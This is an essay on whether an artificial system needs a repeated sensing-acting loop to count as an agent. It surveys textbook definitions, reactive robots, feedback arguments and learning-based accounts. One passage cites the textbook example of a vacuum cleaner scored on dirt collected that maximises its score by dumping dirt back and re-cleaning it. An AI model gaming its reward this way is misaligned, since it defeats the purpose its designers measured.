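# Whether an artificial system needs a repeated loop of sensing and acting to be an agent

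## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, usually based on information about them. The word covers robots and programs that trade or play games, and philosophers also use it for people and animals. Most systems called agents work in a cycle of sensing, acting, sensing what has changed and acting again. Many other useful programs take one input, return one output and stop. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a program like that could be an agent, or whether agency requires the cycle.

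A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can run. It reads source files, produces an executable file or a list of errors, and exits. If the programmer uses the errors to fix a line and compiles again, the first output has affected the second input, but only through the programmer. The compiler starts afresh and treats the corrected file as it would any other.

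An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "cloud". Someone supplies each image, and the classifier's previous label has no influence on which image comes next.

A robot vacuum cleaner's output does change its next input. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a later edition of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of just two squares, A and B. The input is the machine's location and whether there is dirt there. The output is one of four commands: move left, move right, suck or do nothing. The machine's rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. If it starts on square A and A is dirty, it senses the dirt and sucks. It then senses a clean square because it sucked, and moves right, so it next senses square B.

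### Loops, boundaries and training

The vacuum cleaner has a sensing-acting loop, in which it senses its environment, acts on it, and senses it again after the action has had an effect. The compiler and the classifier are single-pass systems. Each takes an input, computes an output and stops, without using the output's effects.

Whether a system has a loop or makes a single pass depends partly on the system boundary, which sets the parts and the stretch of time that count as the system. The program inside the vacuum cleaner takes one reading and returns one command each time it runs, just as the classifier takes one image and returns one label. Someone who looks at the program alone, for one step, sees a single pass. The loop appears only when the system includes the floor, where each command can affect the next reading. The same textbook chapter makes a similar distinction in medical diagnosis.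 It calls picking a diagnosis from a list of symptoms "episodic", because no decision affects the next input, and calls proposing tests and following the patient through treatment "sequential", because decisions affect what comes later. The loop can also include people. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, counts among its agents a diagnostic advising system that perceives and acts through human beings. By that standard, a compiler and its programmer together also have a loop.

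A loop inside a computation differs from a loop of sensing and acting. A calculator can find the square root of x by Newton's method, starting with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replacing z by z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Each round measures the error of the last guess and corrects it, which looks much like feedback. But the calculator is still a single-pass system, because it takes in one number and returns one number, and nothing outside it changes in between.

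Control engineers distinguish closed-loop from open-loop control. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, defines control as closed-loop if the controller measures the output it is controlling and uses the measurement to compute its next action, and open-loop if it does not. A thermostat is closed-loop. For an open-loop example, the essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes a hypothetical car that must follow one precisely known route, so its builder can hard-code every turn. The car never checks where it is, but it is not a single-pass system in any obvious sense, because it may issue commands for an hour and every one of them moves it.

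A policy is a rule that gives an output, or action, for each input or history of inputs, and it is frozen once learning no longer changes it. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train it. In supervised learning, they train a system on separate inputs, each paired with its correct output. The system's guess about one picture, for example, doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, they train the system by reward as it interacts with an environment, and its outputs affect its later inputs. This difference affects what a system can learn to do. Russell and Norvig point out that a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it collects can get the best score by repeatedly cleaning up dirt and dumping it back on the floor, which works only because each output affects the next input.

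How engineers train a system doesn't determine whether it later runs in a loop. They can train a steering network on labelled photographs and then put it in a moving car, where it repeatedly senses and acts. They can also train a policy by reinforcement learning over millions of steps, then freeze it and use it for a single decision, with no loop.

### The textbook definition and what it lets in

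In the first edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Later editions say "actuators" and keep the rest. A percept is the agent's input at one moment, and a percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. Lecture slides that accompany the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, give the formal version:

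f : P* → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A the set of actions. The agent function f assigns an action to every history the agent might have, so it is a policy in the sense above. Written as a table, f needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ rows to cover a lifetime of T percepts. The two-square vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts, so its table needs 4 rows for a lifetime of one percept and about 1.4 million for a lifetime of ten. The simple rule needs only four rows because it ignores everything but the latest percept.

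This function contains no loop. It takes histories as given and does not record where they come from. The published table for the vacuum cleaner includes a row for the history "square A clean, then square A clean again", with the action "right". That history never occurs with this machine, because it moves to B when it finds A clean. The table still needs the row because f has to cover every sequence, including those that the agent's own behaviour rules out. The formalism works equally well for an image classifier, where f returns a label based on one percept, regardless of the past.

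*Agents and Environments*, a chapter section from the same book as *Agents Situated in Environments*, gives another version of the formalism, in which the function takes the agent's past commands as well as its percepts. It initially assumes that the time steps go on forever. The agent's commands still need not affect its percepts. Its examples of agents include a person, a worm, a corporation and a lamp.

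Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their definition covers very simple devices. Even a pocket calculator fits it, if the key presses "2 + 2 =" count as its percepts and showing "4" counts as its action. The 1995 edition calls a clock a "degenerate" agent because it has no sensors and its percept sequence is therefore empty. It moves its hands properly whatever happens outside. If it is taken from California to Australia, it will show the wrong time, but Russell and Norvig do not count this against its rationality because it cannot perceive the journey. They add that if the maker had foreseen the trip and built in the adjustment, the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker.

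They answer the worry by saying that "agent" is a tool for analysing systems and was never meant to divide the world into agents and everything else. The calculator can be treated as an agent, but this is pointless because it doesn't help anyone understand calculators. They consider the analysis useful where a system has significant computing resources and faces nontrivial decisions.

A textbook can reasonably define agents this broadly, but a definition that covers even a clock cannot show that an agent needs a loop. Nor is its breadth evidence that single-pass systems really act, since the textbook states that the definition was not meant to settle such questions. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), complains that the 2020 edition starts from an "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents. If the word is only a tool for describing systems, that premise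 needs less defense than Wong suggests. But a narrower definition is needed to decide whether a program really acts, rather than whether it is useful to describe it that way. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposed one for that purpose.

Outside the textbook, people use "agent" more narrowly. The chapter lists a satellite image analyser among its agent types, whose percepts are pixels and whose action is displaying a category. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not typically consider image recognisers agents, because they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. Both descriptions fit the same machine, but they differ on whether outputting a label counts as acting.

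### What "necessary" can mean

"A loop is necessary for agency" can express at least three claims, and a system may pass one and fail another.

The effect claim is that a system's outputs must affect its later inputs. A system can meet this requirement for only some of its inputs. *Agents and Environments* describes a household program that monitors the price of toilet paper and the number of rolls in stock, and orders more when it should. Its orders change the stock level it will read next week, but presumably not the price.

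The use claim is stronger because it requires what the system does next to depend on the effect it senses. *Feedback is central to agency* supports this claim, describing agents as devices whose behaviour depends on the consequences of their own behaviour. Russell and Norvig's chapter describes a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and tries to plug the nest with nothing, so it doesn't use results of its movements that it might have sensed. The sphex wasp does use some feedback. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check the hole. If an entomologist meanwhile moves the caterpillar a few inches, the wasp comes out and drags it back, and it will do so dozens of times without changing the plan. The wasp uses feedback to correct an act but not to revise the rule behind it, and a defender of the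 use claim has to say which of these agency requires.

Under the history claim, a loop must have shaped the system, through learning or through something like natural selection. The beetle meets this condition because its routine evolved through the successes of earlier beetles. A vacuum cleaner whose programmer typed in the two-square rule does not, although it has a loop and uses it all day. A policy that engineers trained by reinforcement learning, froze and then ran once meets the history condition, but during that run it fails the conditions on effect and use.

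The use claim entails the effect claim, because a system cannot use an effect that never reaches it. The history claim does not entail that either of the others is true of the system now. The frozen policy and the vacuum cleaner with a hand-written program can help us choose between the three claims, but an ordinary image classifier trained by supervised learning cannot, because it fails all three.

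The requirement is also ambiguous about whether the loop has to run or only be possible. Suppose someone unplugs the vacuum cleaner just after its first suck, before it senses the result. Wong's paper separates the question of whether a system is an agent at all from the question of whether a particular stretch of its behaviour is an action. Someone could therefore hold that only systems able to complete the loop are agents, and still count that one suck as an action. This version of the requirement seems more plausible, since otherwise an interruption could determine after the fact whether a system had acted.

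A loop could be necessary for agency without being sufficient. A thermostat senses the temperature, switches the heater, and senses the temperature that results. If a loop is sufficient, the thermostat is an agent, and the lecture slides list it as one. If a loop is only necessary, the thermostat may still lack something else that agency requires, such as goals of its own. A motion-sensitive light switch tests whether a loop is necessary. It responds to its surroundings, but turning on the lamp does not ordinarily change the motion it detects. Chai and Railton place it at the bottom of their scale, as a case of the most basic form of agency with not much agency in it, so they appear to allow agency without a loop. But they also write that ongoing adjustment to "feedback from doing" is inherent in agency. The two statements are consistent only if the basic form is agency in a weaker sense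 than the rest.

Whether an agent needs a loop therefore depends on the sense of "agency" in use. Minimal agency is the least a system must have to count as an agent at all. Wong reports the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that even certain single-celled organisms have primitive agency, where the whole organism coordinates its behaviour. Intentional agency is acting for reasons. Wong also describes Elizabeth Anscombe's account, on which a person acts intentionally when they are in a position to answer the question "Why?" about what they are doing. A moral agent must also be a fit subject of praise and blame, which plausibly requires some grasp of norms. A loop might be necessary for one of these kinds of agency and not for another. A bacterium may count as an agent only because of its exchanges with its surroundings, whereas a person who makes one irrevocable choice and never learns the outcome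 has acted intentionally and may well deserve blame. The dispute about artificial systems is mostly about minimal agency, though both sides also draw on ideas about intentional and moral agency.

The main answers disagree about what the loop contributes. Under loop definitions, the loop is what makes a system an agent. Learning-based and enactive accounts also require a loop, but each adds a condition. In learning-based accounts, the system must learn from its interactions. In enactive accounts, which are modelled on living things, it must regulate them to keep itself going. Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, emphasizes intentions, or commitments to plans that persist and guide later thought. Goal-based and causal accounts focus on what produces an output, and they allow for an agent that decides only once. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance,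 the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, also allows for such an agent. Some of the disagreement depends on facts about machines, especially what feedback adds to a system's performance and whether a neural network can plan within one forward pass, a single run from input to output.

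## The view that a sensing-acting loop makes a system an agent

The idea that a sensing-acting loop makes a system an agent owes much to software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers working on aircraft electronics and similar control software began to distinguish functional systems from reactive ones. A functional system takes an input x, computes an output f(x) and terminates. A reactive system has no final answer to compute because it interacts with its environment on an ongoing basis, and engineers judge it by whether it responds to events correctly and in time. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge applied this distinction to agents in his chapter *Intelligent Agents*, using a compiler as his example of a functional system.

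### Why a compiler can run blindly

Programmers describe a procedure by a pre-condition, which must be true when it starts, and a post-condition, which will be true when it ends. For a compiler, roughly, the pre-condition is that the source files exist, and the post-condition is that a matching executable exists too. Wooldridge treats the post-condition as the procedure's goal, so for him even a compiler shows goal-directed behaviour. But running a procedure straight through works only if the pre-condition stays true until the end and someone still wants the result. Both are usually true for a compiler, because the source files normally stay the same while it runs and the programmer is waiting for the output. Lecture slides for Wooldridge's textbook, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, use the compiler as their example of a fixed environment, where a program can execute blindly.

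A delivery robot in an office cannot rely on either assumption. Suppose its procedure is to go down a corridor, turn left and put a parcel on a certain desk. After it sets off, someone may shut a door across the corridor, or the recipient may go home, making the trip pointless. Wooldridge expects such trouble wherever an environment is too complex to observe completely, contains others who can change it, or is uncertain. A program there has to keep sensing the world after it starts to act, so that it can check whether its assumptions still hold and its goal still matters. It also has to avoid reacting so much that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge compares managers who press on with a doomed project to managers who flit from one project to the next, and considers the problem of balancing these tendencies in software essentially open.

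This is a good argument that programs in changing environments need a loop to do their jobs. It doesn't show that a program without a loop is not an agent, since a robot that drives into a closed door might just be a bad agent. Wooldridge's definition allows for this, because it requires only a computer system, situated in an environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He adds responsiveness to change when he defines *intelligent* agents.

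His mathematics comes closer to building the loop in. Russell and Norvig's agent function takes histories as given. Wooldridge pairs a similar function with a second one for the environment:

action : S* → A

env : S × A → ℘(S)

Here S is the set of environment states, S* the set of finite sequences of them, A the set of actions and ℘(S) the set of all subsets of S. The function env returns every state that could follow a given state and action. There may be several. For example, turning on a heater usually warms a room but may not if the door is open. A history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is possible only if each action aᵤ is action(s₀, …, sᵤ) and each next state sᵤ₊₁ belongs to env(sᵤ, aᵤ). Each function's output now feeds the other, which rules out impossible histories like the one in the vacuum cleaner's table.

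Wooldridge then adds a function see : S → P, which turns states into percepts. His thermostat has only two percepts, "too cold" and "OK", so it cannot distinguish a cold room while John Major is Prime Minister from a cold room while he isn't. These definitions let us state the effect claim exactly, as the requirement that in at least one state, what the system could perceive later depends on which of two possible actions it takes. A classifier that works through a fixed stack of photographs does not meet this requirement. Wooldridge's model still covers the classifier because env may ignore the action, so the model can represent a loop but does not require one.

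### Four properties of an agent

A list of properties from 1995 is more demanding. Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in a survey whose title also begins *Intelligent Agents*, describe a "weak notion" of agency, which they consider the most general use of the word. An agent in this sense has four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
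- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not simply respond to events.

Wooldridge warns in his slides, *Intelligent Agents*, that removing any of these properties leaves you with "software you already have". This is easy to confirm for three of them. Without reactivity, a system is a procedure that runs to its end regardless of what happens around it. Without pro-activeness, it is a set of stimulus-response rules, like a thermostat's. Without autonomy, it resembles an object in object-oriented programming, a bundle of data and operations that other code can call at any time. Wooldridge and Ciancarini write in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* that objects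 do nothing until called, whereas an agent typically runs an "infinite loop" of observing its environment, updating its internal state, and selecting and executing an action.

Social ability fits less well as a condition for minimal agency. Requiring it makes sense for engineers who want programs to negotiate with one another, but it is too strong because it would exclude a robot that works alone on another planet.

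Reactivity is a weaker requirement than a sensing-acting loop, because a reactive system need not have caused the changes it responds to. A motion-sensitive light, for example, is reactive but has no loop. To require a loop, a definition must also include the condition that the system's actions affect what it senses later.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser supplied that condition in 1996 to try to separate agents from ordinary programs. They objected that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output. They also reviewed nine other definitions, asking several times whether a payroll program would qualify. Pattie Maes of MIT required a "complex dynamic environment", but Franklin and Graesser weren't sure that this excluded a payroll program. An IBM white paper required "some degree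 of independence", and they asked whether a payroll program would have that if it called itself on a certain day of the month.

Franklin and Graesser's 1996 paper "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" defines an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and is part of it. The system does its own sensing and acting there, and keeps this up over time. Its actions serve its own agenda, and it performs them so as to affect what it senses in the future.

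Because this view requires an agent to be *situated* in an environment, the same system can be an agent in one environment but not in another. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, though it may become one when someone turns on a light.

The system has to do the *sensing and acting* itself, without needing anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. This requirement would exclude MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on blood infections. Wooldridge's chapter contrasts MYCIN with agents on similar grounds, since a user typed in the facts and a doctor treated the patient. But MYCIN got those facts by asking questions, and its questions affected what information it received next, so it had a loop through the user. Excluding it therefore depends on a rule about who does the sensing. *Agents Situated in Environments* does not adopt that rule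 and accepts advisory systems that perceive and act through people.

*Over time* means that the system persists. Franklin and Graesser consider a group of scheduling agents that gather to arrange one meeting for their users and then disperse. Each member may be an agent, but the group isn't, because it doesn't last.

The requirement that an agent have *its own agenda* is easy to meet, since either evolution or a designer may supply the agenda. If a thermostat's set temperature is enough, it is hard to see why a compiler's post-condition would not be, so the requirement does little to separate compilers from agents.

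The final clause, *so as to affect what it senses in the future*, describes the loop. Franklin and Graesser use this condition, together with persistence, to decide their cases. The payroll program takes input and produces output, but they say its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also runs once and then waits to be called again, so it fails both conditions. A spell checker attached to a word processor typically fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types "might well be an agent". Because the two spell checkers do the same task, Franklin and Graesser conclude that a program's task doesn't settle whether it is an agent. A thermostat and a bacterium both meet every condition in the definition.

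The definition is attractive because people can apply it without deciding whether a machine has beliefs or understands anything. It also explains why the same code can belong to an agent in one setting but not in another, which is hard to account for by looking only at what is inside the program.

### The trouble with the payroll program

The payroll case is less clear than Franklin and Graesser suggest. Many payroll programs add each month's pay to a total for the year, save it, and read it back the next month to work out the tax. If the program underpays someone, that person may complain, and a clerk may change a record that the next run will use. A spell checker also alters a document it may later read again. If any causal path from output to later input counted as a sensing-acting loop, a great many programs that people use more than once would have one.

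Requiring persistence does little to exclude such programs. A thermostat that takes a reading once a minute and shuts down in between also runs intermittently. The payroll program waits longer between runs, but payroll is monthly, and the computer's clock can start each run automatically. Excluding these programs therefore depends mostly on the words "so as to".

A natural reading is that the purpose of the action must include its effect on later input. A thermostat turns on a heater to raise the temperature, which its sensor measures. Nobody designed the payroll program to provoke complaints, so the clerk's correction doesn't count. The saved total is harder to dismiss, because the programmer had the program save it so that the next run could read it.

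A defender could say that the saved file is part of the program's memory, not its environment, so writing to it isn't acting on the world. But the boundary between the two is not always clear. Wooldridge describes a design by Luc Steels for vehicles that collect rock samples on a distant planet. A vehicle carrying samples drops radioactive crumbs on its way back to base, and any vehicle that finds the trail can follow it to the rocks. The crumbs serve as a memory, but they are also part of the vehicles' environment.

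A better defence connects the last clause to the one about the agenda. The system must be trying to bring about some condition that it can sense, and what it senses must guide what it does next. The thermostat's goal is a warm room, and it senses the room's temperature. The payroll program's goal is that people receive the right pay, but it never checks whether they did. This reading gives a good reason to exclude the payroll program, but it turns the definition into a version of the use claim, which is stronger than the effect claim the wording first suggests. It also makes it doubtful that the second spell checker is an agent. If that program changes "teh" to "the" and never checks the word again, it senses the user's typing but not the results of its own corrections.

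### Thermostats and background programs

The definition also covers some simple software, such as daemons, which are programs that run in the background of an operating system. Franklin and Graesser's example of a software agent, Sumpy, runs in a Unix file system, where it moves around, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the system is busy. Sumpy has a sensing-acting loop because compressing a file changes what it will find there later.

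Wooldridge counts xbiff as an agent, alongside the thermostat. Xbiff monitors a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages. Changing the icon doesn't affect the mailbox, so the loop closes only if the user notices the icon and reads the mail, so that xbiff's next check finds nothing unread. Without the user's response, xbiff is in the same position as the motion-sensitive light. Wooldridge's examples therefore fit the idea of ongoing interaction better than they fit Franklin and Graesser's final clause. People who say that an agent needs a loop may mean either of these ideas.

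Defenders of these definitions know that calling a thermostat an agent sounds odd. Franklin and Graesser reply that any definition risks strange results in extreme cases. They concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful as it stands, so they add properties such as learning or mobility to define narrower classes, much as mathematicians define a topological space very broadly and then study special kinds. Wooldridge replies that thermostats and daemons are agents but not intelligent ones, and the slides for his textbook call them "trivial (non-interesting)" agents.

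These replies are reasonable if the question is about minimal agency, since even simple systems can meet a minimal standard, but they would be weak if calling something an agent were supposed to make it responsible for what it does. Someone who thinks thermostats obviously aren't agents can add further conditions and still hold that compilers aren't agents because they lack a loop.

### Robots without a central reasoner

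The robots that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built at MIT are the best-known evidence against the view that the important part of agency is the reasoning between sensing and acting, and that the loop is only its outward sign. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should have separate parts for sensing, planning and execution. That design has a single large loop, in which information has to pass through every part before the robot can move.

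Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the robot's control system into layers that each produce a behaviour. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the second makes the robot wander, and the third makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Brooks debugged each layer thoroughly, left it unchanged and then built another on top, which could suppress signals in the layers below. The layers consist of simple machines that exchange messages, with no shared memory and no central control within a layer.

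*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a robot called Allen. Its first layer of control treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the sum of these forces set the robot's direction. A second layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds. A third steered towards distant places, but obstacle avoidance kept pushing the robot off course. The third layer detected this by measuring how the robot had actually moved, without any report from the lower layers, and sent corrections down to them.

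Herbert, a later robot, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans. Its behaviour-producing modules did not communicate with each other. One used a laser to find a can and line the robot up with it, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started work when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract with it as usual. Brooks explained that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot needs less of an internal description of its surroundings if it senses them appropriately and often enough.

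Franklin and Graesser count both Herbert and each of its layers as agents. If they are right about Herbert, agency doesn't require a central reasoner or an explicit plan. But Brooks was mainly arguing about how to build *intelligent* systems, and the robots don't show whether the loop is necessary, because he removed the central reasoner and kept the loop. To find out, one would have to consider a system that reasons about what to do but never senses the result.

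The robots also did not use feedback all the time. One of them, Squirt, hid in dark corners. After hearing a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it drove in a straight line towards where the noise had been, ignoring its light sensor for a fixed time. It would be strange to say that Squirt stopped being an agent during the drive and became one again at the end. A sensible loop requirement therefore has to apply to the system as a whole, not to every stretch of its behaviour.

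Wooldridge points out that robots that respond only to their immediate surroundings take a short-term view, that it is hard to see how they could learn, and that designers struggle to understand the interactions among many layers. These problems gave engineers reasons to bring back explicit goals and plans, as belief-desire-intention architectures do. But a robot with these limits is still an agent, even if it can achieve less.

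### Why feedback might be central

*Feedback is central to agency*, an essay by Alex Flint, argues that feedback matters because it lets a device reach its target in circumstances that its builder did not know in advance. On Flint's account, an agent moves the whole system around it towards a target configuration, and it does this in a wide variety of environments. A car with hard-coded turns reaches its destination on one known route, but once there are other vehicles in unknown positions, it needs to sense them and adjust.

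The device can be as simple as a thermostat. Flint also describes a more elaborate one, an autonomous car that considers many plans for the next few seconds or minutes, simulates each one to check for collisions, and follows the best. The car's movements affect the traffic, which changes what the car observes and so what it plans next. Flint calls this a "two-level adaptive system" because the internal search gradually improves a plan while the car as a whole corrects its course. A tree, as far as anyone knows, runs no internal search, but it grows less where something blocks the sunlight, regrows lost limbs and adapts its roots when its water source shifts. Flint thinks it would be rash to call trees unsophisticated when no one can build a machine as robust.

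The argument is strongest when nobody can know the environment in advance, and weaker when a system can get all the information it needs at once. For example, a route planner might receive a complete and accurate map, including every obstacle, and return a full list of turns. It would return a different list for a different map, so it can cope with a wide variety of environments although it never senses anything twice. Its output does depend on consequences, as Flint requires, but the planner predicts them rather than observing them.

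A defender of the loop can reply that real maps are never complete and soon go out of date. That is true, and it repeats Wooldridge's point about the compiler. But it shows only that a system needs the loop to succeed reliably in a world like this one, not that it needs the loop to be an agent at all.

Flint describes the car's internal search as an adaptive system in its own right. If any kind of feedback were enough to make a system an agent, the search would still be an agent after someone removed it from the car, and so would the calculator that finds square roots by Newton's method. To exclude them, a defender of the view has to require, as Franklin and Graesser do, that the feedback pass through an environment that the system senses and acts on.

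### Engineering definitions in 2026

Engineers still define AI agents by the loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss agents based on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. Each agent combines a model with software that lets it plan a step, act by using tools, observe the outcome and repeat. A system without this loop does not count as an AI agent in their report. The requirement has little to do with sophistication, since they say that rule-based automation systems, self-driving cars and chess engines also have such loops.

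Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, survey the same kind of system and trace their definition to Wooldridge and Jennings. They define an agent as a "goal-directed closed-loop system" that perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. The closed loop separates agents from single calls to a model and from fixed automation scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. This is the use claim, because a script whose outputs happened to alter its later inputs would still not count as an agent. Like Reid and colleagues, they treat the model as one component of the agent, alongside the software that runs the loop.

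Both definitions are stipulations for a practical purpose. An organisation that has to control its software has good reason to single out programs that keep acting on the results of their own actions. The definitions are good evidence that this distinction is useful to engineers, but they give no independent reason to think that a single model call could never be an action. Guo and colleagues also say elsewhere in their survey that a single prompt wrapped around one model "can still function as a lightweight agent", which is hard to reconcile with their definition unless something runs the model repeatedly and returns the results to it.

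## Views that a loop is needed but not enough

Loop definitions count a thermostat as an agent, which sounds odd even to their defenders. Two other accounts also require a loop but add a condition that a thermostat doesn't meet. For the philosopher Patrick Butlin, the system must have learned from the effects of its own outputs. In the enactive account, which has roots in theoretical biology, the loop must help keep the system itself in existence.

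### Dretske's conditions and the image classifier

Butlin starts from the work of Fred Dretske, a philosopher who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that an output of type B must meet to be an action on Dretske's account:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
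2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A system is an agent if it performs actions in this sense. For example, a bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird pecks at some pellets while exploring and finds them tasty, a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection would not have formed if the state had nothing to do with red pellets, because pecking would not have led to tasty food. Dretske therefore holds that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of something like a belief.

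Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same arrangement without any learning. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must correlate with the season. One could answer that without the learning condition both would be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He adds that an agent plausibly needs some independence from what its designer knew. He then grants Dretske the learning condition but admits that it needs more defence.

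Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that a system must learn to be an agent. An agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must in some sense belong to it, and on his account a system comes to own a mechanism by learning. His example is a program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then steps left or right, and the program has to step the same way to block it. Nobody tells the program what the arrows mean. As successful moves change the program's internal probabilities, control gradually passes to it from the designers. But the designers still chose the learning rule and decided what would count as success, so it isn't obvious that they have handed over all the control that matters.

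Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. An algorithm then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. After enough images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". It causes that output because of the correlation, since training preserves the weights that lead from the pattern to the right answer. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet Butlin thinks it pursues no goal. Its function is to classify images, but a heart also has a function and is not an agent.

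This objection will not persuade everyone. Russell and Norvig list a satellite image analyser among their agents, and someone who agrees with them can accept that AlexNet is an agent too. (Dretske could not have accepted this, because he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.) Butlin's case is stronger if there is a principled difference between AlexNet and learning systems that do seem to be agents, and he finds one in how they learn.

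### Learning from what an output makes possible

A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number and, unlike the labels AlexNet learned from, does not show what the best output would have been. Each output also affects the next input, so to do well over an episode (a run of interaction, such as one game), the system has to learn how to reach situations where more reward is available.

Butlin's "instrumental view" makes this difference decisive. Something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

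1. Some of its outputs are selective responses to its inputs, and it came to produce them through a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

A small example shows what this sensitivity involves. A system starts in state s₁, where it can grab or wait. Grabbing pays 1 and ends the episode. Waiting pays 0 and leads to state s₂, where the only available action, collecting, pays 10 and ends the episode. In Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves that estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

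R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. When the episode has ended, there is no next action, so the middle term is 0.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the system corrects the whole error each time. The first time it waits, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for waiting does not change. It then collects. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for collecting rises to 10. The next time it waits, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for waiting rises to 9. It stays there because the error is now 0 + 9 − 9 = 0. The estimate for grabbing settles at 1, so the system waits.

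Real systems usually correct only part of the error each time, which limits the effect of flukes. If this one corrected half, its estimate for waiting after each of the first four tries would be 0, 2.25, 4.5 and 6.19, and would continue toward 9. The system also has to explore. If it grabbed first and then always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would keep grabbing and never learn about the 10.

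A learner that trains on immediate reward has no middle term in its error, which is just R − Q(s, a). Its estimates settle at 1 for grabbing and 0 for waiting, so it grabs in every episode. Even if someone makes it wait and it collects the 10, that reward never affects its estimate for waiting. The episodic learner waits because of what waiting makes possible, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly suggests that systems seem like agents when they pursue a goal through steps they do not value in themselves.

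Other methods reach the same choice in different ways. R-Max builds tables of where each action leads and the reward in each state, then calculates the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. It would wait if it planned two steps ahead and grab if it planned only one. Monte Carlo control plays many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action. It would learn that waiting is good without representing that waiting leads to s₂. DQN, a 2015 system that reached human-level scores on Atari games, combines Q-learning with a deep neural network that takes screen pixels as input. On Butlin's view, all of these are agents because the effects of their outputs on later inputs influence what they learn.

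### Bandits, planners and frozen policies

A multi-armed bandit problem is like a row of slot machines that pay out random amounts with different averages. The learner has to find the best machine, but its choice does not change the situation it faces next. Butlin concludes that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents, since they can succeed without making use of any effect of their outputs on later inputs.

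Bandit learners are harder to exclude than this suggests. A good one will sometimes play a machine with a poor record to learn more about it, giving up some expected reward now so that it can choose better later, and this seems to give the play instrumental value. Butlin could reply that the play changes only the learner's information, not the environment, but he would then need to explain why information is the wrong kind of benefit.

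A pure planner is a program that receives a model of its environment from a programmer and calculates the best policy. In the example above, it would work out that waiting is worth 9 and wait on its first try. Butlin says it is not an agent, because it has learned nothing and has little autonomy. He takes a similar view of a robot whose programmer has worked out an efficient route through one maze. The robot's moves are instrumental, but it did not learn them.

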